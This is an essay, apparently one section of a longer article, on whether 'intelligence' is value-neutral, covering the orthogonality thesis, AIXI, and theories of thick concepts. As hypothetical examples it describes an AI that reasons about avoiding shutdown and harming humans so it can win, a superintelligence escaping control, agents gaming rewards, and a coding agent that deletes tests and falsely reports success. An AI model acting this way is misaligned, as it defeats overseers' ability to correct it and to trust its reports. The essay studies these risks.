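In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why we cannot measure an agent's intelligence by averaging how much it values the outcomes it achieves. Economists represent preferences by numbers called utilities, but the scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by five and adding three would change its average without changing any of its choices. We therefore cannot use the average to judge whether a philanthropist is more intelligent than a paperclip maximiser. Optimization power depends only on how the agent ranks outcomes, which stays the same when the scale changes, so we can use it to compare agents that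 want different things.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", or getting good results in many areas without using vast resources, and did not equate it with the number of bits. A reader's comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* illustrates the difference. A village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account can bring about far more of what he wants than Einstein could, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Natural selection produced butterflies, which human engineers could not build, but it took billions of years, so Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization* (2008) calls evolution stupid by human standards. He suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, but later admitted that this was "handwaving". The formula for bits therefore measures what an agent achieves more precisely than it measures intelligence.

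### Good relative to a goal

All these definitions are evaluative in a sense, because a high score means that the agent did well. Defenders of the neutral view reply that it did well relative to a goal, much as a good knife is good for cutting. A cook and a murderer can agree about which knife cuts better, and so can someone who wishes that neither of them had one. Guan's philosophy thesis, *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, describes goodness in this sense as a measure of actions with respect to an end.

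Yudkowsky makes the same point about a Toyota Corolla. Very few possible arrangements of its atoms would make a working car, so its designers had to hit a tiny target. He calls the car optimized for that reason, not as praise, since the same is true of a Hillman Minx, a much older and humbler car. He also warns that people use "good" both for what is worth wanting and for what helps them get it. A powerful optimizer may be very good at bringing about things that are not worth wanting.

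The evaluation also supports different conclusions than ordinary praise does. One of Anderson's conditions for a thick concept is that applying it entitles people to conclude something about what ought to happen. From the fact that an agent has exerted 8 bits, we can conclude only that we have a reason to help it if we want what it wants, and a reason to stop it if we don't.

This defence works best for the technical concepts. "Good knife" needs no explanation, because everyone knows what knives are for. "Intelligent" implies no such standard purpose, so a listener may assume one that they approve of. The formulas rule this out by taking the goal as an explicit input, but they do not show that the ordinary word is neutral.

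### Armstrong's argument from theoretical agents

No agent can have a higher universal intelligence than AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter defined before he and Legg wrote their paper. At each step, AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has observed so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, because it would need the exact value of K.

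Armstrong begins his defence of the orthogonality thesis with the fact that AIXI works with any reward signal. A designer can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal by rewarding the agent whenever it produces what the goal requires. AIXI would use the same procedure to maximise paperclips as to maximise human health. So at least in theory, the highest possible intelligence can serve any measurable goal.

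An AIXI-like agent cannot exist, so it is weak evidence about agents that can. Armstrong therefore imagines giving such an agent the task of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue some goal G effectively. Only the design has to be possible for the argument to work. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to say that, for some G, even this designer would fail, a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would fail, and neither evolution nor training by reward could ever produce such a machine. Armstrong considers these "extraordinarily strong claims".

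These claims are less independent than they look, since Armstrong acknowledges that the later ones follow from the first, that no efficient real-world algorithm could have goal G. Someone who already believes that will expect all the other attempts to fail. The list shows how much an opponent must accept, but does not prove that any of it is false. One claim, that a human society determined to achieve G could not do so, does seem implausible in its own right, because people have devoted themselves to an enormous variety of ends. But a society can work hard towards something out of fear or for pay, without having it as a final goal, and the thesis is about final goals.

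Armstrong argues separately that people could build human-level AIs with a very wide range of goals, assuming they can build such AIs at all. In some designs the goal is a separate function, which a programmer could replace. Other designs, such as neural networks, may not have a separate goal function, so for these he relies mainly on the diversity of human motives. There have been saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, and he thinks it reasonable to assume that we could give an AI any goal that some human has had. He makes much the same exceptions as Bostrom.

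The argument from AIXI depends on Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as success in obtaining reward, which makes AIXI the most intelligent agent. If an intelligent agent must also be able to question its goals, AIXI may be a perfect optimizer without being perfectly intelligent. An agent that came close to AIXI's performance would still be extremely powerful, whether or not we called it intelligent.

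### A definition without goals

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, leaves goals out altogether. Choi defines the intelligence density of a system as:

intelligence density = log2(number of independent outputs) ÷ length of the system's description in bits

Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not allow a shorter description of the other. The definition is meant to capture the difference between memorising and knowing. A table of all products of single-digit numbers has 100 entries and takes up about 700 bits, which gives a density of about 0.01. The table needs more entries to cover larger numbers, and its density falls towards zero as they are added. The multiplication method taught at school needs only the small table and some rules for carrying, about 800 bits in all, and works for numbers of any length. For two numbers with n digits each, its density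 is roughly 6.6n/800, or about 0.08 for ten digits and 0.8 for a hundred. Choi says that a system knows a subject if its density grows without limit as the problems get larger, while its description stays the same length.

This definition requires neither a specified reward nor correct answers. Choi describes a system that generalises but gets things wrong as powerful and poorly calibrated, not as unintelligent. Choi replies to the objection that intelligence requires goals by saying that the definition measures the capacity that makes it possible to reach them.

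Choi's definition still relies on a standard of success. Choi accepts that a source of truly random numbers technically meets the criterion, because it also produces endless independent outputs from a short description. Choi distinguishes such a source from a useful system by appealing to correctness, which depends on a subject that someone has specified. Correct multiplication is not a moral standard, so the definition may still be morally neutral. But it is less helpful for Bostrom's purpose than the definitions that mention goals, because knowing that a machine has an efficient method of multiplication does not tell us what it will calculate, or why. Choi regards the definition as a complement to Legg and Hutter's measure.

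### Working out what a system wants

Optimization power has the opposite difficulty, because no one can calculate it without first deciding what the agent prefers. Yudkowsky raises this problem himself. Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a jumbled sequence of heads and tails. If we say they preferred this sequence to all the others, they have exerted log2(2^30) = 30 bits of optimization power. If we can choose the ranking after seeing the result, we can give any sequence the same score.

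He answers that we should attribute preferences to a system only if this gives us a shorter description of what it does. Stating the coin's preferred sequence would take as long as reporting the flips, so the description would be no shorter. With a chess computer the description is much shorter, since we can predict that it will win without predicting any of its moves. Armstrong's rougher rule is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is probably one of its goals.

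These are standards for a good explanation, and they do not favour good goals over bad ones. To place an agent on Bostrom's intelligence axis, we may have to find out what its goals are, but we do not have to approve of them. Similarly, an archery judge has to know which target an archer was aiming at, but the archer can be equally accurate with any target.

In practice, a mistake about an agent's goals leads to a mistake about its skill. A program that loses every game of chess may be playing badly, or it may be very good at losing on purpose. People also recognise goals like their own more easily, so they may underrate a mind with unfamiliar goals. Yudkowsky argues that we can sometimes recognise skill without knowing the final goal. If we found alien machinery in space with flexible cables that could carry huge currents without resistance, we could tell that the cables were an excellent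 way to transport electricity, even if we did not know what the aliens wanted it for.

Legg and Hutter avoid the problem because the tester chooses what to reward. But a low score could then mean that the agent lacks the ability or that it doesn't care about the reward.

### Success without intelligence

Guan objects that agents can perform well without being intelligent. A student can solve a mathematics problem by blindly following a procedure, and a homeowner can make a fortune because prices in the neighbourhood happen to rise.

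Definitions that require success in many environments can handle both cases, because the student's procedure will fail when the problems change and the homeowner's luck will not help with anything else. A harder case is Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table filled in beforehand. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would be intelligent if its table were large enough for it to succeed in a wide range of environments, and say they "simply do not care" how it does so.

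Choi does take the table's size into account. Even for 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the table would need 10^400 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Its intelligence density would be about 10^−400, effectively zero.

People who take a neutral view of intelligence can disagree about whether it matters how a system gets its results. If it does matter, intelligence is more than good performance, but it may still be independent of goals. A machine that uses general rules instead of a lookup table can still use them to make paperclips. Guan goes further and proposes that intelligence arises from a network of motivations and the ability to adapt, which would make motives part of intelligence. Those motives would not have to be good, since a swindler's motives may also be numerous and adaptable.

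## The view that general intelligence includes judging one's own goals

Some philosophers think that intelligence in the full sense includes judging which goals are worth pursuing, as well as working out how to achieve them. On this view, a swindler or a paperclip maximiser that plans brilliantly without asking whether the plan is worth carrying out has a gap in its intelligence. They would therefore expect a mind far more intelligent than ours to be better at judging what to pursue.

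### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to work out how to achieve a goal we have set ourselves, and to achieve it. He praises it if the goal is noble and calls it "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about what is good for human beings. It requires both cleverness and virtue, because "it is impossible to be practically wise without being good".

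Aristotle's reason is that deliberation starts from a premise about what is best, and only a good person sees the right one. A greedy man might reason faultlessly from the premise that money is the best thing in life. Aristotle accepts that a clever bad man can work out how to get what he wants, and has in one sense deliberated correctly, though he gets "a great evil" by it. A person can therefore deliberate well relative to a particular end, but deliberating well without qualification also requires the right end.

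By these definitions, the paperclip maximiser is extremely clever but has no practical wisdom. Cleverness is close to what Bostrom means by intelligence, so Aristotle could have accepted the orthogonality thesis as a claim about cleverness. He also gives little reason to hope that a machine will become good by becoming smarter. In his account, virtue gives people the right goals, and they cannot develop practical wisdom without it. He observes that young people can excel at mathematics and still lack practical wisdom, which takes experience.

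### Two meanings of intelligence in one argument

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn of an AI catastrophe use "intelligence" in two senses without noticing. They reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it (the singularity claim).
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
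3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, which is human-like intelligence across domains. They think this includes reflecting on one's goals. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to given goals. But read this way, the argument is invalid, because a key word changes meaning between the premises.

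Müller and Cannon say they are "not just complaining" that the central terms are value-laden, and cite Cave for that complaint. Their objection does not depend on whether people use "intelligent" as praise.

Bostrom's own definitions show how the ambiguity could arise. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he listed "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills" among the fields in which a superintelligence would far outperform people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". But the orthogonality thesis, as he stated it in 2012, concerns only skill at prediction and planning.

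Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom". If this meant Aristotle's practical wisdom, every superintelligence would have good goals by definition, so the paperclip maximiser would not be one. Bostrom probably did not mean this, since the paperclip maximiser is his own example of a superintelligence. He may have meant only the intellectual part of wisdom, such as giving sound advice, which a mind could do better than us without following the advice itself. His 2014 definition, which mentions only cognitive performance, fits this narrower reading better.

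Müller and Cannon then ask whether either meaning could work in both premises. One option is that both premises are about general intelligence. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Even someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to think that this is a poor way to spend a life. Müller and Cannon infer that a generally intelligent machine could do the same, and that the orthogonality thesis would then need "very substantial new arguments".

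The human evidence shows only that some intelligent agents revise their goals after reflection. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which requires only that some possible agents would keep their goals or exchange one bad goal for another, and many thoughtful people have kept terrible aims.

Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. The program AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it endangers nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider other ways of winning. Müller and Cannon imagine a much improved version, AlphaGo+++, and list the thoughts that the standard argument attributes to it. It realises that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it supposedly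 never concludes that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, because they see no reason why a machine that can think beyond the game to consider robbing a bank could not also ask whether winning matters.

They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep redefining the problem as the situation changes. The general may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But this example does not quite support their conclusion, because she has changed her means and kept her goal. To judge the goal itself, she would have to ask whether the war was worth winning, and a general can be brilliant without ever asking that.

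Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could cause great damage if people designed or used it badly, so they do not conclude that AI is safe.

### A machine that understands ethics and does not care

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to reach goals, so a machine with enough of it could turn the world into paperclips. Häggström can't think of any aspect of intelligence that would be useless for every goal. Even moral reasoning could help a machine predict which of its plans people would resist.

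Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but doubts that it would often change it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it decides not to switch.

Häggström imagines an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to smash the paperclip maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds. The machine offers instead to build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maximiser accepts for the sake of the paperclips. Bostrom had listed other exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of honouring its commitments so that others would trust it, or it might have wanted all along to become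 compassionate.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. Häggström later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals of this kind, which is part of the dispute.

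We can test the reply on a version of AlphaGo+++ that is excellent at ethics. It can explain why killing its opponent would be wrong and find mistakes in the work of human philosophers, but its only goal is still to win at Go. Häggström distinguishes between being able to consider a statement and being able to conclude that it is true. This machine can do both with the statement that killing all humans would cause more suffering than pleasure, but its reaction would be "Yes, but so what", as Häggström puts it.

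If such a machine is possible, Häggström's reply succeeds. The machine would surpass people at moral reasoning as well as engineering, so it would meet Bostrom's 2014 definition, and it would be as hard to control as any other superintelligence. It could even judge that winning at Go is a trivial goal by any moral standard. Müller and Cannon's phrase "reflect on goals" can suggest both judging a goal and giving it up, but these are different. The orthogonality thesis allows for reflection and moral judgment, but it implies that an agent could judge its goal trivial and still keep it.

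Müller and Cannon anticipate this response. They allow that an agent might have moral insight without moral motivation, but regard this as an extra assumption that needs defending. They also ask whether a superintelligence with no motivation at all is possible, and whether it would be dangerous. Those two questions don't arise for the Go machine, because it has a strong motive and lacks only a moral one. The remaining dispute is whether an agent can fully understand that something is wrong and not care.

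### Moral knowledge and moral motivation

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung defends the orthogonality thesis against two arguments that a superintelligence must be moral. The first, as he presents it, is that moral reasoning and intelligence depend on each other. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features is connected with learning to respond to its other features, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. In a shorter summary of the paper, Dung adds Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, though Werner Heisenberg was a striking exception.

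Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no wish to act on them. It would also have a reason to keep its existing goal. Dung compares it to a footballer who wants her team to win. She has a reason to keep wanting this, because if she stopped she might join the other side, which would be bad for the team.

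But people do change their final goals, and Dung offers two explanations of why machines might differ. First, people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they never revise. Hunger strikers seem to count against this explanation. Second, the training of AI systems may fix their goals independently of their reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns whatever behaviour earns it the most reward, and developers can reward almost anything. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether developers could choose rewards as freely when training a system to handle a broad range of complex real-world tasks.

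This reply does not fully answer Railton. The argument about the footballer is about why an agent that already has a goal would keep it, while Railton's suggestion is about how agents learn to respond to moral considerations. If learning about the world usually produced some moral concern, superintelligent machines with terrible goals might be possible but rare. Dung accepts that this would be consistent with the orthogonality thesis as stated but would still undermine the argument for AI risk.

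The second argument comes from metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are and whether they can be true. It combines three claims, which Häggström collectively calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

- Moral realism is true, so there are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Moral internalism is true, so an agent that grasps what it ought to do is motivated to do it.

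*Against Coercion* (2026) expresses a similar hope. It suggests that if moral truths are as real as mathematical truths, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about moral values, whether or not the designers want this. But realism alone would not be enough, since a machine could know moral truths, as it can know theorems about prime numbers, without wanting to do anything about them. The paper adds that the AI must be "a genuine moral agent". If that phrase already means an agent that cares about morality, the condition assumes what the argument was supposed to show.

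The premises have substantial support among philosophers. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism and 45% favoured the opposite view, externalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both realism and internalism. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

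Internalism also comes in different strengths. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines it as a necessary link between a sincere moral judgment and "at least a minimal motivation" to act on it. A minimal motivation may not be enough to make someone act. Häggström mentions an addict who robs his elderly mother to buy heroin, and such a person may do so reluctantly. Häggström's version of the argument therefore requires a stronger internalism, on which moral judgments motivate the agent enough to act. Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgments motivate only people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet those conditions.

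Dung nevertheless grants internalism, the view that sincere moral judgments always motivate, but argues that it would not guarantee a moral superintelligence, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Internalists usually accept that a professor of ethics could write excellent papers and feel no inclination to behave well. They say only that the professor does not sincerely judge that cheating is wrong, and perhaps uses "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong. Dung finds it "not comforting" that internalists could likewise conclude that a machine had not made a genuine moral judgment if it said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips.

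One could answer that the machine would then lack some moral knowledge, so it would not surpass humans in every domain and, by some definitions, would not be superintelligent. But the missing knowledge need not make it worse at chemistry or persuasion, and Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity even if it were superior in only some strategically important domains. Dung's point also weakens Müller and Cannon's case, because a machine could then escape human control without having everything they include in general intelligence.

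Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true but does not rule it out, so he treats it as a reason to lower the probability of catastrophe, though not to zero. He also describes an intermediate possibility that Armstrong suggested. As an AI's goals change, they trace a path through the space of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could end almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is right, it always ends at the morally right goal. But there might be a limited number of endpoints, some good and some disastrous, and designers would have to start the AI close enough to a good one.

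### Having values and having good values

Bostrom's critics can also argue that intelligence requires values of some kind, without claiming that it leads to moral truth. Francis Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, extends the argument about evolved minds to machines. No agent in the real world can examine every possible course of action. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns, has 30^60 (about 4 × 10^88) possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. An agent has to ignore nearly all of its options, and Heylighen thinks it needs values to pick out the relevant ones.

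Heylighen argues that language models, the systems behind chatbots, meet this need by learning human values from the texts they are trained on. They produce plausible continuations of a text, and plausibility depends partly on what the text's human authors would find acceptable. If someone asks a language model to design a paperclip factory, it will not suggest human flesh as a raw material. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these systems.

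Heylighen's argument gives us a reason to expect an intelligent agent to have some values, but the chess example suggests that they could be trivial or cruel. Chess programs beat world champions without examining every sequence of moves, and the only values that guide their search are estimates of what helps them win. A paperclip maximiser could likewise be excellent at judging what is relevant to making paperclips. If language models do acquire decent values from human writing, that is a result of how developers train them, and it does not show what goals other intelligent machines would have.

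Heylighen gives further reasons to distinguish having values from having good ones. Natural selection promotes selfishness, and many social animals compete for dominance. If AI agents could copy themselves and vary, they might evolve values that conflict with ours and, for example, compete with us for electricity. Heylighen also says language models need safeguards against users who ask how to make a bomb. These safeguards would be unnecessary if a model's skill could serve only good aims.

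Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, takes the opposite view and separates intelligence from wisdom. For Chang, intelligence is the ability to pursue a given goal, while wisdom includes judging whether anyone should pursue that goal at all. A wise system would also consider how far ahead to look, whose interests to count and which losses would be irreversible. Chang imagines a coding agent told to clean up a software project. It deletes the tests that would reveal errors, removes inconvenient files and reports success. Chang concludes that developers must add wisdom as a separate layer and cannot expect it to emerge as systems become more capable.

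Chang considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would already be wise, because long-term consequences, other people and irreversible losses all affect whether it reaches its goals. Chang replies partly by appealing to the orthogonality thesis, but this will not persuade anyone who rejects the thesis because they think intelligence includes wisdom. The example of the coding agent is not decisive either, since most people would call a programmer who did the same thing incompetent. Chang's better evidence is that language models still flatter their users and act unsafely even though they have become much more capable. This shows that wisdom does not automatically improve as fast as capability, but not that the two would remain separate at every level of capability. Chang admits that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom is not sharp.

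The objection is partly right, because a paperclip maximiser would need some of what Chang calls wisdom. It would plan centuries ahead and avoid losing metal it could never recover. It would also study the people its plans affected, since they might help or interfere. But none of this would give it a reason to treat their suffering as bad in itself. Intelligence may therefore require an agent to be far-sighted and careful and to understand people well, but not to care about them for their own sake.

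Even a machine with morally good values might not be good for humans. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, though they do not advocate this view. Häggström recalls that Bostrom discussed a similar possibility in *Superintelligence*. If the correct morality is to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence that acted on it might rearrange all the matter it could reach, including our brains, into whatever form produces the most pleasure. Bostrom suggested that we compromise by letting it have almost the entire accessible universe and keeping the Milky Way for ourselves. Häggström points out that we might be able to impose such a compromise if the Tall Order were false, but that if it were true, the superintelligence would do what morality required, whatever we had asked for.

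## Whether the evaluation in "intelligent" can be separated from the description

If the evaluation in "intelligent" can be separated from the description, researchers can measure machine intelligence without praising it by using only the description. If the two are inseparable, a neutral measure will have to measure something other than intelligence. Most of the philosophical argument about separability concerns words such as "courageous" and "chaste", and not all of it applies to "intelligent".

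### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell published the best-known argument against separability in 1981. He was arguing with non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgments express attitudes such as approval and do not state facts. Many of them held that "courageous" picks out a neutral feature of people's actions, to which speakers add their approval. McDowell objected that someone who knew only the neutral feature could not use the word properly. His argument has four steps:

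1. Suppose that a thick concept combines an evaluation with a neutral description, and that the description fits exactly the things the concept covers.
2. An outsider who learned only the description could then apply the concept correctly to new cases, without understanding why anyone cares about them.
3. No outsider could do this.
4. Therefore, the concept does not combine an evaluation with a neutral description that fits the same things.

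In a passage that Elstein and Hurka's *From Thick to Thin* (2009) quotes at length, McDowell sees "no difficulty" in learning to use a word without sharing the community's admiration. His outsider not only lacks that admiration but does not even try to make sense of it. Williams, who adopted the argument, thought anthropologists could learn a foreign community's thick words, but only if they grasped the point of those words in imagination.

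In *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, Croom defends the third step with an example. Suppose we define courage as strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who wants to read in a hospital room full of crying babies, and slaps each baby to silence it, fits the definition but is not courageous. Croom also cites Stephan Burton's example of "delicate". Delicate things are often small, pale and fragile, but most small, pale, fragile things are merely bland.

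These examples show only that two particular descriptions fail. Hare thought a neutral equivalent was always possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the neutral equivalent of "chaste" "des-chaste". In Hare's view, an outsider could predict what people would call chaste by noticing how new cases resemble old ones. McDowell's followers reply that the resemblances are themselves evaluative, so the outsider would not notice them.

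### Shapelessness

This reply depends on shapelessness, the claim that the things an evaluative concept covers share no pattern that anyone could describe in non-evaluative terms. For example, a person can be cruel by hitting someone, mocking them or refusing to speak to them, and it is hard to say what these acts have in common without using the idea of cruelty.

The claim that cruelty is shapeless is stronger than the claim that we cannot define it. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, which nobody could have worked out from the meaning of "water". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shapelessness rules out a similar discovery about an evaluative concept. If "intelligent" is shapeless, psychologists will never find a neutral property that all and only intelligent people have.

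Even if the things we call intelligent share no pattern that can be described in neutral terms, our values may not be the reason. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that general factors, which have nothing in particular to do with evaluation, can explain why we group things under a word without being able to describe what they share. If evaluative words are shapeless in this way, many other words will be too. "Game" is a plausible example, since it is hard to say what chess, skipping and solitaire have in common. So failing to find a neutral pattern in intelligence would not show that our values unify the concept.

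### Separate parts without a neutral equivalent

Many defenders of separability accept that McDowell's outsider would fail, but argue that this does not refute their view. They hold that a concept can have separate parts even if its descriptive part does not by itself determine what the concept covers.

Burton proposed that a thick word means "good (or bad) in a certain way because of some particular instance of" a general description. For "selfish", the description is putting oneself before others. Someone who takes a benefit for herself when she could have given the same benefit to each of two other people may not be selfish, but she may well be if there were seven. The word's meaning doesn't specify how many people it takes. A particular case is selfish because it is bad in a certain way, so an outsider who knew only the general description could not tell the cases apart.

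Elstein and Hurka offer two kinds of analysis. In one, the description limits which features can make something good but doesn't specify one. For example, a distribution is just if it is good because of some feature of how it shares things out. Someone who favours equal shares and someone who favours shares in proportion to merit therefore have the same concept of justice but disagree about which distributions are just. But calling an act "distributively just" merely because it is kind misuses the phrase.

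On a similar analysis, calling someone intelligent means saying that they are good in a certain way because of some of their mental abilities, without specifying which ones. This fits the case of the two psychologists who agree on all the facts about singing and algebra but disagree about whether singing shows intelligence. They can share the same concept, and because it is limited to mental abilities, neither would call someone intelligent for being tall.

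In another analysis, the description itself contains an evaluation. Courage involves accepting harm for the sake of a good that outweighs it. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because Greek civilization was worth more than the harm they accepted, whereas someone who refuses a robber demanding "a nickel or your life" is foolhardy. To call someone courageous, we have to evaluate the goal as well as the person.

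On Curry's account of intelligence, the evaluation can be separated from the description. The account defines intelligent people as comparatively good at intellectual problems worth solving, and we can judge whether a problem is worth solving without thinking about intelligence. For example, a disease is worth curing even if someone finds the cure by luck.

Separating the evaluation in a concept from its description does not require a neutral description that covers exactly the same things. This answers McDowell, but it helps AI researchers less than they might hope. Jonathan Dancy objected that, on analyses that separate the two, any descriptive meaning could stand alone as a neutral concept. Elstein and Hurka agree that it could, but as a different and much broader concept. Without the evaluation, "distributively just" would cover every distribution, fair or unfair, and "intelligent" would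 cover everyone with any mental abilities. Researchers would then have to decide which abilities to count, which would create a new definition rather than remove the praise from the old concept.

### A concept that is evaluative throughout

Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, also defends inseparability. He thinks that even saying thick concepts unite evaluation with description is misleading, because it suggests that two separate things have been joined. He holds that "wicked" is as evaluative as "bad", only more specific. Similarly, "intelligent" could be a more specific way of evaluating a mind, with no neutral description to separate out.

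But Kirchin also has an unusually broad view of evaluation. He believes that a concept can be evaluative even when a speaker uses it without approval or disapproval, and suggests that "similar" and "relevant" may be evaluative concepts. On this view, "intelligent" could be wholly evaluative even when a judge calls a fraudster intelligent without praising him. This makes inseparability easier to accept and less of a threat to a neutral measure of intelligence. Scientists use "similar" and "relevant" all the time, and if "intelligent" is evaluative only in the way that "similar" is, they can measure intelligence without committing themselves to admiring it.

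### "Lewd" and "intelligent"

All these analyses assume that the evaluation is part of the word's meaning. Väyrynen's *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013) argues that it isn't, though speakers usually convey it when they use the word. When people call a show lewd, their main point is usually that it is sexually explicit beyond certain limits. They take it for granted that such displays are bad, and listeners understand this because they know that most people who use the word think so.

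*Thickness and Evaluation* (Eklund 2014) sets out Väyrynen's two main kinds of evidence, one of which comes from people who see nothing wrong with sexual display and so avoid the word "lewd". They will not say "Madonna's show is lewd", and Väyrynen thinks they will also avoid saying that it isn't lewd, asking whether it is, or saying what will happen if it is. If "lewd" partly meant "bad", they should be happy to say that the show isn't lewd. Their reluctance suggests that the word conveys disapproval however they use it.

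The other kind of evidence is that speakers can set the disapproval aside. Someone can say that, whether or not the show is lewd, there is nothing bad about its being sexually explicit. But nobody can say, and mean literally, that someone is a bachelor but not a man. Eklund's example is a carnival-goer who complains that the carnival wasn't lewd and hopes it will be next year.

Defenders of the usual view have replies. The philosopher Brent Kyle points out that "she isn't chaste" tends to suggest that she is unchaste, much as "he isn't happy" suggests that he is unhappy. This could explain why people who reject the values behind "chaste" avoid saying that someone isn't chaste. If being chaste includes being good in a way they do not recognise, they think that nobody is chaste, and they may avoid asking "Is she chaste?" because the question wrongly suggests that someone might be.

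People who avoid the word "lewd" reject the value judgment it conveys. Gatley proposes that teachers avoid the word "intelligence" for a different reason, the harm that testing does, and even writes that "we all want intelligent politicians, doctors and lawyers". The proposal looks like the same kind of objection because teachers who followed it would avoid telling pupils either that they are intelligent or that they are not.

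A closer counterpart would be someone who sees nothing good in mental ability. Such a person could still naturally say "She is very intelligent, whether or not that is a good thing". If "intelligent" meant "good in a certain way", this person would have to say that nobody is intelligent, which is hard to believe. Klotz, who doubts that general intelligence helps a species to last, uses the word freely. In this respect "intelligent" seems more like "athletic", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as often used to evaluate but not itself evaluative. People who think sport is a waste of time still call sprinters athletic. These are judgments about how a few sentences sound, and experiments on thick terms can test them more reliably.

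People sometimes use "intelligent" with dismay, as when detectives realise they are up against an intelligent fraudster, but this does not settle whether the evaluation can be separated from the description. Similarly, "frugal" is usually praise, but it is a criticism when said of someone whose job is to provide hospitality. Väyrynen (2011) argues in *Thick Concepts and Variability* that such shifts are compatible with several theories. The word's meaning might allow for different evaluations in different situations, or the speaker might be conveying something beyond what the word means.

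If Väyrynen is right about "intelligent", researchers can use the ordinary word neutrally by making clear that they do not intend the praise. But Eklund points out that the view is about words and leaves open whether some properties are accessible only to people with a certain outlook. Others could still talk about such a property by borrowing the word, as someone who overhears the name "Bob" can use it to talk about Bob. A researcher without that outlook might then be able to use "intelligent" correctly in conversation but need other people's judgment to apply it to new cases.

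### Predicting what people will call intelligent

Indifference to intelligence does not by itself stop someone from predicting which new feats people will call intelligent, as McDowell allowed. Someone bored by chess, for example, can predict that people will admire a clever sacrifice.

Someone who could not see why anyone cares about solving problems would find it harder to learn how to apply "intelligent". But given a long list of intelligent feats, such as proving a theorem, repairing an engine with a hairpin and seeing through a confidence trick, this outsider might conclude that intelligence is finding a way to reach a goal in unfamiliar circumstances. This rule mentions success only relative to a goal, and the outsider could probably use it to classify many new cases correctly. McDowell's third step is therefore less convincing for "intelligent" than for "chaste" or "courageous".

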